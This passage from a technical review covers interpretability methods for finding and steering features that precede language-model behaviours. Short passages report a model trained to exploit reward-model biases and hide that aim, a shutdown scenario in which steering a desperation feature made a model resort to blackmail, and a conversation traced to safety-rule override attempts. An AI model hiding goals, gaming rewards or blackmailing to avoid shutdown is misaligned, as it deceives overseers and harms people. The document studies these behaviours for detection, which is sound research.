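The researchers tested the temporal SAE on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B against a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which also divides its dictionary into nested parts but has no loss for agreement. Probes on the temporal SAE's features were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. The temporal SAE accounted for 75% of the variance in Gemma's activations, and the others for 75% and 76%. Steering with 30 of its features also gave a better balance of effect and coherence. Strong steering with the other SAEs often made the model repeat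 a token.

Slow change could be a disadvantage in a search for anticipatory features. When Bhalla and colleagues spliced unrelated texts together, some features stayed active well into the next text. At the last prompt position, such a feature might still reflect the user's message. Some of what precedes a reply can also change within a few tokens, as the emotion values just before Claude's replies did, and a loss that rewards similar activations at neighbouring tokens discourages features that change so quickly.

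### One set of features for each turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged the activations over all the tokens $T$ in one turn of a conversation and trained an SAE to rebuild the average:

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbf{x}_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert\bar{\mathbf{x}} - \hat{\bar{\mathbf{x}}}\rVert_2^2$$

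Averaging reduces the influence of single words. In a 200-token reply, a feature with a strength of 10 on one token contributes 0.05 to the average, while a feature with a strength of 1 on every token contributes 1. Averaging also leaves far fewer feature values to read. An SAE with 128 active features per input gives 128 values for the whole reply, or 25,600 if it encodes each token separately.

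The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic but used an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the assistant's turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. The active features in a per-token SAE concerned digits and numerical reasoning. In the turn-averaged SAE, one active feature was labelled as incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, and another as stating wrong numbers with confidence.

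The researchers chose this example by hand to illustrate the contrast, and Claude wrote the labels. The example also doesn't include the correct answer to the same puzzle for comparison. If chatbots usually get such puzzles wrong, a feature that responds to the puzzle itself would get the same label.

For a more systematic comparison, the researchers used 2,000 turns that they had kept out of training. To get one list of features per turn from the per-token SAE, they either added up each feature's activity or took its highest value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read a list and tried to pick out the matching turn from ten candidates. The researchers also had Claude summarise each turn under 24 headings, such as tone, certainty and intent, and used a separate text model to measure how similar the feature labels were to the summary:

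| Features | Correct turn out of ten | Similarity to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 74% | 0.663 |
| Per-token, added up | 87% | 0.647 |
| Per-token, highest value | 95% | 0.617 |

Per-token features are better for telling turns apart because they often correspond to a particular word in the text. But when Sonnet chose which list described a turn more completely, it picked the turn-averaged list 77% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary. The full paper reports 79.7% for the comparison with lists based on the highest value.

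That preference depends on how the researchers ran the judge. When they supplied the opening of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, the preference fell to 50.6%, which is no better than chance. Across four set-ups with two judge models, it ranged from 51% to 84%. The turn-averaged features also score slightly higher on the similarity measure, which doesn't need a judge.

The researchers also used the contrasting instructions from *Persona Vectors* to look for features of particular behaviours. They ranked features by their average activity in replies that showed a trait divided by their average activity in replies that didn't. For sycophancy, the top ten included features for compliments and for agreeing with the user, but the first was for friendly farewells. The top feature for making things up was labelled as declining to predict uncertain events, which is closer to the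 opposite behaviour.

### Rebuilding a passage or predicting its neighbour

An average over a passage still contains traces of its wording and layout, and an SAE that must rebuild the average will represent those too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, therefore compared rebuilding a passage with predicting a neighbouring one. They took adjacent chunks A and B of 32 to 512 tokens from the same document and ran each through the model separately, so that neither chunk's activations contained information from the other. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ are the average activations and $D(\cdot)$ is the SAE's output, the main terms of the losses are

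$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A\rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert D(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B\rVert_2^2 + \lVert D(\boldsymbol{\mu}_B) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The researchers call the SAE trained with the first loss Mean-Chunk and the SAE trained with the second loss Cross-Chunk. If two neighbouring passages describe the same volcano in different words, the subject of one helps to predict the other, but its wording mostly doesn't. A third SAE, Joint-Chunk, combines the two tasks, with 80% of the weight on rebuilding.

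They trained all of these on one billion tokens of general text with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model without chat training, and compared them with a standard SAE and a temporal SAE trained on the same text:

| Test | Best chunk-level result | Standard SAE | Temporal SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled features with a consistent meaning beyond surface form | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| Finding a passage from the same document with few shared words | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | Below 64.1% | 64.1% |
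| Detecting a change of plan without words such as "wait" | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | Under 5% | Under 5% |

In the second test, the right passage had to rank in the top five of 749 candidates, which would happen less than 1% of the time by chance. Mean-Chunk also did best at steering, according to a judge that scored the change in meaning and the coherence of the text. The temporal SAE did better than the chunk-level SAE on passages of reasoning with their usual cue words intact.

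Of these training tasks, predicting B from A is the closest to anticipating what comes next. However, Cross-Chunk also predicts A from B, using the same encoder and decoder. Its training therefore favours what the two passages have in common, such as their subject, and does not particularly encourage learning what will come next.

### Working backward from the output

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, changed the target in another way. They trained the features in each layer to predict the features in the next layer, working backwards from the last layer towards the first. "Backwards" here refers to the order of the layers, not to going from a reply back to the prompt.

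Training has two phases. In the first, each layer's SAE learns to predict the next layer's full activation from 64 active features. In the second, the number of active features drops to 32 and the targets change. For the last of the $L$ layers, numbered $L-1$, the loss compares the model's original next-token probabilities, $p$, with the probabilities computed from the features, $\hat{p}$. For each earlier layer $t$, it compares the predicted features of the next layer, $\hat{\mathbf{z}}^{(t+1)}$, with the actual ones:

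$$\mathcal{L}^{(L-1)} = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,\hat{p}), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \lVert\hat{\mathbf{z}}^{(t+1)} - \mathbf{z}^{(t+1)}\rVert_2^2$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

The researchers tested the method on eight models with 124 million to about 2 billion parameters, against seven baselines that included ordinary SAEs and SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. The method's features each connected to a narrower set of features in the next layer than any baseline's did, although training directly encourages something close to this. As a more independent test, they steered the models with each method, adjusting the strength so that every method changed the output probabilities by the same amount. They then measured the effect on sentiment and on the choice of true answers.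 Their method did best in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and significantly better than every baseline in 12.

The size of the advantage varied. In GPT-2 Medium, steering shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.186, compared with 0.171 for the best baseline and 0.139 for an ordinary SAE. These shifts were measured against a model whose activations already pass through the features at every layer, so they don't show how well the method would steer the original model.

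The final target, next-token probabilities, could be a problem for finding features that anticipate later behaviour. At the last prompt position, these probabilities concern only the first word of the reply. If a feature matters there only because attention carries it to later positions, it would not reduce the loss at the last layer. The second phase may therefore discard it in favour of features for the opening word.

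### Describing a reply and preceding it

A turn-averaged feature of a reply describes the reply, because nobody can compute the average until the model has finished writing. Its value also conceals when the feature was active. Projecting an average activation onto a direction $\mathbf{d}$ gives the same number as averaging the projections:

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

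Suppose a 100-token reply corrects the user only in its last 40 tokens. If the projection is 5 on those tokens and 0 before them, the average is 2, the same as if the projection were 2 throughout. The average therefore doesn't show where in the reply the projection was high. This matters for the friendly farewell feature, which ranked first for sycophancy but may have been inactive until the end of the reply, where farewells come.

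Reading such features on the user's turn, which is complete before the reply begins, is one way to make them informative in advance. The SAE must then be trained on user turns too. Der and colleagues measured reconstruction error as a fraction of the activations' mean squared length. In layer 21, an SAE trained only on assistant turns had an error of 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Training on both lowered the error on user turns to 0.101. But a feature of the user's turn reflects what the user wrote, so one that detects an anxious message may predict a comforting reply no better than a text-only baseline.

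The last prompt position is a stricter test, but researchers can't apply the turn-averaged SAE there directly, because its error on single tokens was 1.799, worse than the 1 that an output of all zeros would score. They could instead project the activation onto the feature's direction, or use the nested SAE that Der and colleagues trained, in which half of the features must rebuild the turn's average and the full set must rebuild each token. The nested SAE's error on single tokens was 0.167, close to the 0.162 of an ordinary SAE, though the judge preferred its descriptions much less often. With either method, researchers would still have to label replies to new prompts and check whether the feature's value predicts the labels.

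Another possibility is to build anticipation into the training. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation at the last prompt position and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{reply}}$ is the average activation over the reply, the loss could be

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert D(\mathbf{h}) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{reply}}\rVert_2^2$$

This is the Cross-Chunk task in one direction only, from prompt to reply. It would probably still produce many features for the conversation's subject, which the prompt and reply share, so the features would need the same tests.

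None of the main experiments in these papers compares a feature's value at the last prompt position with the behaviour that follows. Der and colleagues come closest, with a method that traces how features of earlier turns affect features of later ones. They wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. Each question raised the related paragraph's share of the influence on the output above its share for a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Per-token features gave almost the same results. In a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense, they traced the nonsense back to features for attempts to override the safety rules and for nuclear weapons.

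The researchers checked the estimated influences by adding a small vector along an earlier feature's direction throughout its turn. The later feature nearly always moved in the predicted direction. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that features of one turn affect features of the next. However, they traced these influences in finished conversations. To learn how often a given reply follows when an earlier feature is active, they would also need conversations in which the feature was active and the model replied differently.

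## Testing whether a feature stands for a behaviour or for particular words

Suppose a search finds a feature that is more active before replies that correct the user than before other replies. It may stand for correcting, but it could also promote the word "Actually", detect false claims about animals, or respond to any text in which someone is wrong. Five tests help distinguish these possibilities. The "correcting" feature is an invented example, because researchers have so far applied the tests piecemeal and mostly to other behaviours.

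| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature rise before the correction starts? | It may precede the behaviour | It responds to a correction that is already in the text |
| Does it survive paraphrase and translation? | It doesn't depend on one wording or language | It tracks particular words |
| Does it still separate replies that begin with the same words? | It carries information about more than the opening | It predicts the opening, which predicts the rest |
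| With a fixed opening, does steering change the later reply? | It can influence the correction itself | It may act only through the opening, or only predict |
| Does it stay inactive when a text merely discusses correcting? | It separates correcting from talk about correcting | It stands for a topic |

### Before the correction, and in other words

To test the timing, the researcher records the feature at every token of the user's message, at the last prompt position and throughout the reply. In "Fruit bats find food by sight and smell; they are not blind", the correction begins at "they", so a feature that first becomes active at "not" is responding to the correction. If the feature is already active at the last prompt position, its value there should be lower for the matched question about a textbook that says bats are nocturnal. Otherwise it may rise before every reply, as OpenAI's assistant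 persona feature does.

A rise at the word "blind" in the user's message is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the claim as false and still not correct it. The researcher therefore needs some false claims that the model doesn't correct. If the feature is as active before those replies as before corrections, it stands for false claims rather than corrections. Zhao and colleagues used similar exceptions to separate harmful requests from refusals.

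Researchers should vary the wording of both the user's message and the model's reply. The user can write "My textbook says bats are blind", "Since bats can't see, how do they find fruit?" or the same question in French. The model can correct the claim with "they are not blind", "that's a common myth" or "bats see quite well". The researcher sets a cut-off for the feature's activation on one group of wordings and applies it unchanged to the others, since a new cut-off for each language could hide a failure to generalise. Each new reply also needs its own label for whether it corrects the claim, because the model may correct people less often in French.

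If the feature predicts corrections that mention a myth but misses plainer ones, the SAE may have split the behaviour across several features, which the researcher can test as a group.

### Fixing the opening

Most software for running open models lets a researcher write the first words of a reply and have the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. Prefilling shows whether a feature predicts anything beyond the opening. Suppose that replies that open with "Actually" correct the user 90% of the time, and replies that open with "Fruit bats" do so 20% of the time. When the feature is high, 80% of replies open with "Actually", and when it is low, 10% do. The rest open with "Fruit bats". The overall correction rates are then

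$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$$

The feature contains only information about the reply's first word, even though it looks like a good predictor of corrections. If the researcher makes every reply begin with "Fruit bats", the correction rate is 20% whether the feature is high or low. If the feature stood for correcting, the rate would still differ between high and low values.

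Prefilling the reply doesn't change the feature's activation at the last prompt position, because the model computes it before processing the reply. The opening should leave both outcomes possible, such as "Fruit bats" rather than "No, that's wrong". Testing several openings is better than testing one, because a model may continue oddly from words it wouldn't have chosen. Kwon's study of recognition and criticism also includes controls for opening words.

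The same set-up works for steering. The researcher prefills the reply with "Fruit bats find food by", strengthens the feature only at the last prompt position, and samples many continuations. The change can reach later words only through attention. If the share of continuations with a correction rises from 20% to 60%, while a random direction of the same length leaves it near 20%, the feature can influence the correction itself. Steering at every token of the reply would be less informative, because a feature that only promotes "not" or "myth" could produce that word anywhere in the reply.

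If nothing changes, the researcher can't conclude much, because the intervention may have been too weak, the model may have another way to produce the same correction, or the relevant information may be at an earlier token.

### Talking about corrections

Some prompts involve a correction that the model should discuss, translate or acknowledge, without correcting the user. For example, a user might ask how a teacher should correct a pupil who thinks bats are blind, ask for a French translation of "You're wrong, bats can see", or mention that their sister once corrected them about bats. If the feature is as active on these prompts as it is before real corrections, it stands for the topic of correction rather than the behaviour.

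The feature's values should be clearly higher before real corrections than before text that only discusses corrections. They need not be zero before such text, because the model may need to represent correcting in order to write about it. A feature that fails this test may still predict corrections in everyday conversation, where people seldom discuss them, but it would raise many false alarms in a chatbot for training teachers.

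### Why top examples and the logit lens can mislead

The full set of tests can take thousands of labelled replies for each feature, so researchers usually shortlist features first, using the texts on which each feature is most active (its top examples) and the tokens that the logit lens lists for it. Top examples don't show what a feature does, because a feature that recognises corrections and a feature that helps to write them could both be most active on forum posts in which people correct each other.

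The logit lens can list tokens that a feature promotes only as a side effect, because a feature in a middle layer may affect the output mainly by activating other features. A feature for reporting that someone was mistaken could promote "wrong" and "actually" as strongly as a feature for contradicting the user.

Statistical rankings can also pick the wrong features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) kept the upper half of a set of top-ranked features and replaced the lower half with features chosen at random from similar and lower ranks. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the original.

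### Separate scores for input and output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each SAE feature one score for what activates it and another for what it makes the model write. Both scores start from the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens, $\ell$. For the input score, the researchers took 20 to 100 texts on which the feature was strongly active and noted the token with the highest activity in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the fraction of them that also appear in the logit-lens list:

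$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthened the feature by a large amount. They then found which of the 20 tokens ranked highest among the model's predictions for the next word. With $r$ for that token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they computed

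$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Two features of Gemma 2 show the difference. One, in layer 8, has a logit-lens list full of forms of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has a list full of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With suitable steering, the model continued "She saw" with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. From the logit lens alone, both features would look like good candidates for making the model use the words in their lists.

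Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were often high and output scores were near zero. The last third showed the reverse, and features in the layers between scored low on both. The few features that scored high on both tended to produce words that accompany the top token. For example, a "contact" feature made the model repeat "lenses".

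When the researchers kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, steered texts contained an average of 1.1 to 1.4 tokens from the feature's list, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 before filtering. This test favours features with high output scores because the test and the score use the same list of tokens. AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods, is more independent because a judge model rates whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. For the 9-billion-parameter chat model, filtering features at an output score of 0.1 raised the combined rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

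The two- to threefold improvement the paper describes is relative to AxBench's published scores for SAEs, 0.191 and 0.140. The researchers' own runs without the filter already scored higher, so the filter alone improved scores by a factor of about 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

For anticipatory features, the output score is more useful as a warning than as a filter. A supposed correcting feature that scores high and lists "Actually" among its top tokens probably promotes that word. But the score measures only the effect on the next token after a neutral prompt, so a feature that leads to a correction 20 tokens later, and only when the user has made a false claim, could score near zero. Both scores are also low in the middle layers, where features are least specific to one language, so filtering by output score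 could remove the features most useful for finding behaviours.

### Ranking look-alike features by what they feed

In the preliminary May 2026 study that supplied the two "green" features, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner at Anthropic looked at which later features each one affects. Their features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE, but its features read from one layer and write to later ones.

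The two green features were active on the same token of the question about grass and sat in similar middle layers, and the top examples for both were mostly computer code about the colour green. To distinguish them, the researchers ranked the later features that each one feeds. They started from virtual weights, which measure how strongly one feature's output would push another feature up or down, given the model's parameters. Because a large virtual weight means little if the two features are never active on the same text, they weighted each connection by how the features are active together on real text, a measure they call TWERA. If the weighting were simple multiplication, a connection of strength 2 between features that are active together 0.1% of the time would count for 0.002, and one of strength 0.5 between features that are active together half the time would count for 0.25.

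Suppressing one green feature made the model answer "Red". That feature fed into features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes saying "green". The other green feature was connected to numerical colour codes, which explains why suppressing it had an effect only when the researchers asked for the code for green.

For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three candidate features had logit-lens tokens that seemed related to blue. Judging by the later features, the first seemed to be for naming the colour blue, the second for the red, green and blue channels of screens, and the third for colour in general. Only suppressing the first changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

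Each of the ten look-alike groups that Claude Opus 4.7 ranked contained three to five features, and suppressing only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt. The effective feature appeared twice in every position in the list, so a group of three needed six rankings and a group of five needed ten. If the model placed the effective feature at rank $k$ out of $n$, the score was

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

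This is 0 for first place and 1 for last. Second place out of five scores 0.25, and random ordering averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and logit-lens tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Adding the logit lens to the top examples improved the score by 0.011, and adding the later features improved it by 0.076. Even with all three, the effective feature in a group of five would rank, on average, between second and third. There were also only ten groups, so if every group counts equally, moving the effective feature from last place to first in one group would change the average by 0.1, which is more than the gain from the later features. Each group also had exactly one effective feature, whereas a real shortlist may contain none or several.

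The researchers then applied the method to features related to desperation, using a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several candidate features had similar top examples and logit-lens tokens, but only one fed into features that suggested acting on desperation. The others fed into features for discussing it, and one of these appeared to concern describing a willingness to act. Of all the candidates, only the feature linked to acting made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

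Tests need to distinguish a feature for correcting someone from one for text that merely discusses corrections. If the feature mainly activates features for reporting verbs such as "corrected" and "pointed out", it probably stands for descriptions of corrections. If it activates features for contradicting the person addressed, it is a better candidate for the behaviour itself. The desperation example, in which steering produced blackmail, covers only one scenario, and the researchers don't report how often this happened. The tests on the ten groups checked only whether suppressing a feature changes an answer, so they provide little evidence about behaviours that develop over a long reply.

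### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns an activation into words by replacing the later layers with an estimate of their average effect, whereas the logit lens skips those layers.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each entry of the final layer's activation changes when a researcher slightly changes each entry of an earlier activation. Let $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ be the activation in layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The lens averages the Jacobian over positions and prompts:

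$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The researchers used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, they multiply it by $\mathbf{J}_\ell$, normalise the result and apply the unembedding $\mathbf{W}_U$:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathbf{W}_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{J}_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\right)$$

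The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ set to the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. Suppose a model's activations have two entries, and the unembedding turns the first into "Hello" and the second into "Actually". For the activation (1, 0), the logit lens gives "Hello". If the later layers usually move the first entry's value to the second, $\mathbf{J}_\ell\mathbf{h}$ is (0, 1), and the Jacobian lens gives "Actually".

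On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens gave readable results earlier, from about a third of the way through the model. The researchers also tested six kinds of prompt in which the model must work out a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the immediate prediction. The Jacobian lens found the word more reliably on all six, though by a small margin on two.

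An earlier team had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this aim from users. At the start of this model's replies, even to unrelated questions, the Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens. It listed neither word for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens didn't find either word, even in the model with the hidden aim.

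An outside assessment, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, calls the Jacobian lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens. It adds that the Jacobian lens shows which variables a model holds, but little about how the model computes them. Outsiders can try the lens on open models through Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page.

### Words the model may say later

The Jacobian lens can list words that the model is disposed to say later, because the average includes positions after $t$. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added the lens direction for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message. In most trials, Claude reported the word, but only at the point in its reply where it named the thought.

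A high score for a word doesn't mean that the model will say it. The lens combines effects on the current prediction with effects on later ones, so its list of words doesn't show when a word would appear. Because the lens averages over many texts, it shows what an activation tends to make the model say, not what the model will say in a particular conversation. In the last few layers, the list mostly turns into a prediction of the next token.

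Another limitation is that each entry is a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and a behaviour such as correcting has no token of its own. A researcher would have to choose a group of words, such as "wrong", "false", "myth" and "but", and could easily pick those that happen to fit the data. Choosing the words and layers before looking at the labels avoids this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether groups of lens tokens can separate a model's behaviours. It took its layers from the range Gurnee and colleagues had identified, so the labels couldn't influence that choice.

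### What lens readings add to the tests

The lens can surface relevant words before a user's message ends, which gives some evidence on timing. In the message from a user who has taken Tylenol, Gurnee and colleagues read the activation at "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything. The top words were "safely" and "safe" for the ordinary dose, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the overdose. In nine other messages that mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at or near the top before the message ended.

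The base model's replies expressed similar sympathy, but these words usually reached the top only after the reply had begun. So an early rise isn't necessary for the behaviour. A correcting feature that is inactive during the user's message could still activate later and contribute to the correction.

Translation gave a clearer result. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the middle layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing the lens directions for these words with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". The directions for English words therefore affected an answer in another language, although a one-word answer is a much simpler target than a correction.

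The closest published case to correcting comes from prefilled replies. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then prefilled its reply with the option it had rejected. The capitalised token "BUT" scored high right after the words "Option A" or "Option B". It scored much lower when they prefilled the model's preferred option, a factual error or an obviously wrong preference for someone else.

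"BUT" didn't signal an upcoming objection. It scored highest after the rejected preferences, where the model argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in another 11%. In the one remaining case, the model backtracked only to say that it had no preferences. "BUT" scored much lower after factual errors and wrong preferences for other people, where the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case. Words such as "false" and "despite" appeared before the self-corrections, but they also appeared after the rejected preferences.

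A rhyming experiment provided evidence that a lens direction can influence a later part of the reply. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. However, they made the swap at every position, so the result doesn't show that a change before the line began would have been enough.

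A direction can also be present without affecting the task. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whether the model was naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, or continuing the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. The researchers suggest that routine processing bypasses these directions. If correcting a common myth is routine for a model, the lens might list "myth" while the correction depends on something else.

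Lens readings are least reliable when a text merely mentions a concept. In one experiment, a prompt named a concept, such as a kind of fruit, and the model then copied an unrelated sentence. The mention alone put the concept at the top of the lens on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it made this only slightly more common. When the model was told not to think about the concept, it appeared there about as often as when it was merely mentioned. It appeared clearly less often only when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task.

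In another task, the prompt named two strategies, repeating the last choice or switching, and said whether the last choice had made the model happy or sad. Only words for the strategy that suited this outcome appeared strongly at the end of the prompt. Swapping the directions for the two strategies reversed the model's choice.

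## Steering replies with a direction

Researchers use steering to find out whether a direction that passes the tests for timing, wording and topic influences the reply. They also steer for practical reasons, such as keeping a chatbot in its usual role. In both cases, the software that runs the model changes the activation $\mathbf{h}$ along a direction $\mathbf{d}$ at a chosen layer and token position, and the remaining layers use the new value.

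### Four ways to change an activation

The simplest operation adds a multiple of the direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

In the invented model whose greeting direction came from a difference of means, $\mathbf{d}$ is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and one prompt gave the activation (1.5, 0.2, 0.5), which projects to 1.3. Subtracting 2 units means setting $\alpha$ to −2:

$$\mathbf{h}' = (1.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.5) - 2\,(0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8) = (0.3,\ 0.2,\ -1.1)$$

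The new projection is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 − 1.1 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is below the cut-off of 0.75, so the classifier predicts no greeting. The projection always changes by exactly $\alpha$ because $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1. The classifier's prediction follows from the arithmetic alone, so testing whether the model stops greeting people requires checking its generated replies.

A researcher can instead remove the component along the direction, which sets the projection to 0 whatever it was before:

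$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

In the example, removing the component gives (0.72, 0.2, −0.54). The projection at that layer is then zero for every prompt, but zero may not be a neutral value. In the invented model, it is close to −0.5, the average for replies without a greeting. If the two averages were 6 and 9, removing the component would push every activation far outside its normal range.

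With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher can set feature $i$ to a chosen value $c$ by adding only the difference between $c$ and the feature's current activity:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{h})\right)\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Adding only the change in a feature's activity, multiplied by its decoder vector, preserves the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Suppose a greeting feature has decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$ and an activity of 0.9, and the activation's projection onto $\mathbf{d}$ is 1.3. Setting the activity to 3 adds 2.1 units and raises the projection to 3.4. Setting it to 0 subtracts 0.9 and leaves a projection of 0.4, because other parts of the activation also point partly along $\mathbf{d}$.

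Capping changes the activation only when its projection goes past a limit $\tau$. For an upper limit, the formula is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \max(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{d} - \tau,\ 0)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Replacing max with min turns $\tau$ into a lower limit. The operations differ most in what they do to prompts that would not have led to a greeting anyway:

| Operation | A projection of 1.3 becomes | A projection of −0.5 becomes |
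|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2 units | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| Remove the component | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

### Layer, strength, positions and duration

If researchers steer in an early layer, the model may not yet have computed anything about the coming reply, and many later layers can undo the change. In the last few layers, little computation remains, so steering there mainly affects the next word. Researchers usually try several layers on validation prompts. The best layer for steering may not be the one the direction came from. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used an SAE trained on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B but got better results by adding its directions at layer 33.

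The same $\alpha$ can be negligible in one model and overwhelming in another, because the length of a typical activation varies between models and layers. Lu and colleagues therefore scale their steering to the average activation length at the chosen layer, much as OpenAI did with its assistant persona feature. For one experiment in *Many Are My Names*, the researchers steered at a quarter or half of their selected features' average peak activity, to stay within the range the features reach on their own. Their earlier search steered much more strongly, at twice a feature's highest activity.

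The model is also more sensitive to some features than to others. McKenzie and colleagues calibrated the steering strength separately for each feature, looking for the value at which a judge model scored the steered answers 30 out of 100 on average. When every feature had the same strength, some produced gibberish and others barely changed the answer.

Researchers also choose which token positions to steer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, changed a single position in a single layer. By Tsui's account, Turner and colleagues added their vector at the first few positions of the prompt, while the refusal study removed its direction at every position in every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a written instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, so steering every token with the same strength imitates an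 instruction poorly. Their method trains a small model to choose a separate strength for each token.

The effect also depends on how long the steering lasts. Steering only at the last prompt position, as in the test with a prefilled opening, ends before the first word appears. Steering throughout the reply usually has a larger effect, but it continues after the behaviour has occurred, so a model steered towards greeting may greet the user again in the third sentence. A compromise is to steer for only the first 20 tokens or so.

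### Measuring what changed

Researchers mainly measure how often the behaviour occurs across many sampled replies at several steering strengths, using the same written test that defined the behaviour. They also score coherence, because a model that answers every question with "Hello hello hello" would have a perfect greeting rate.

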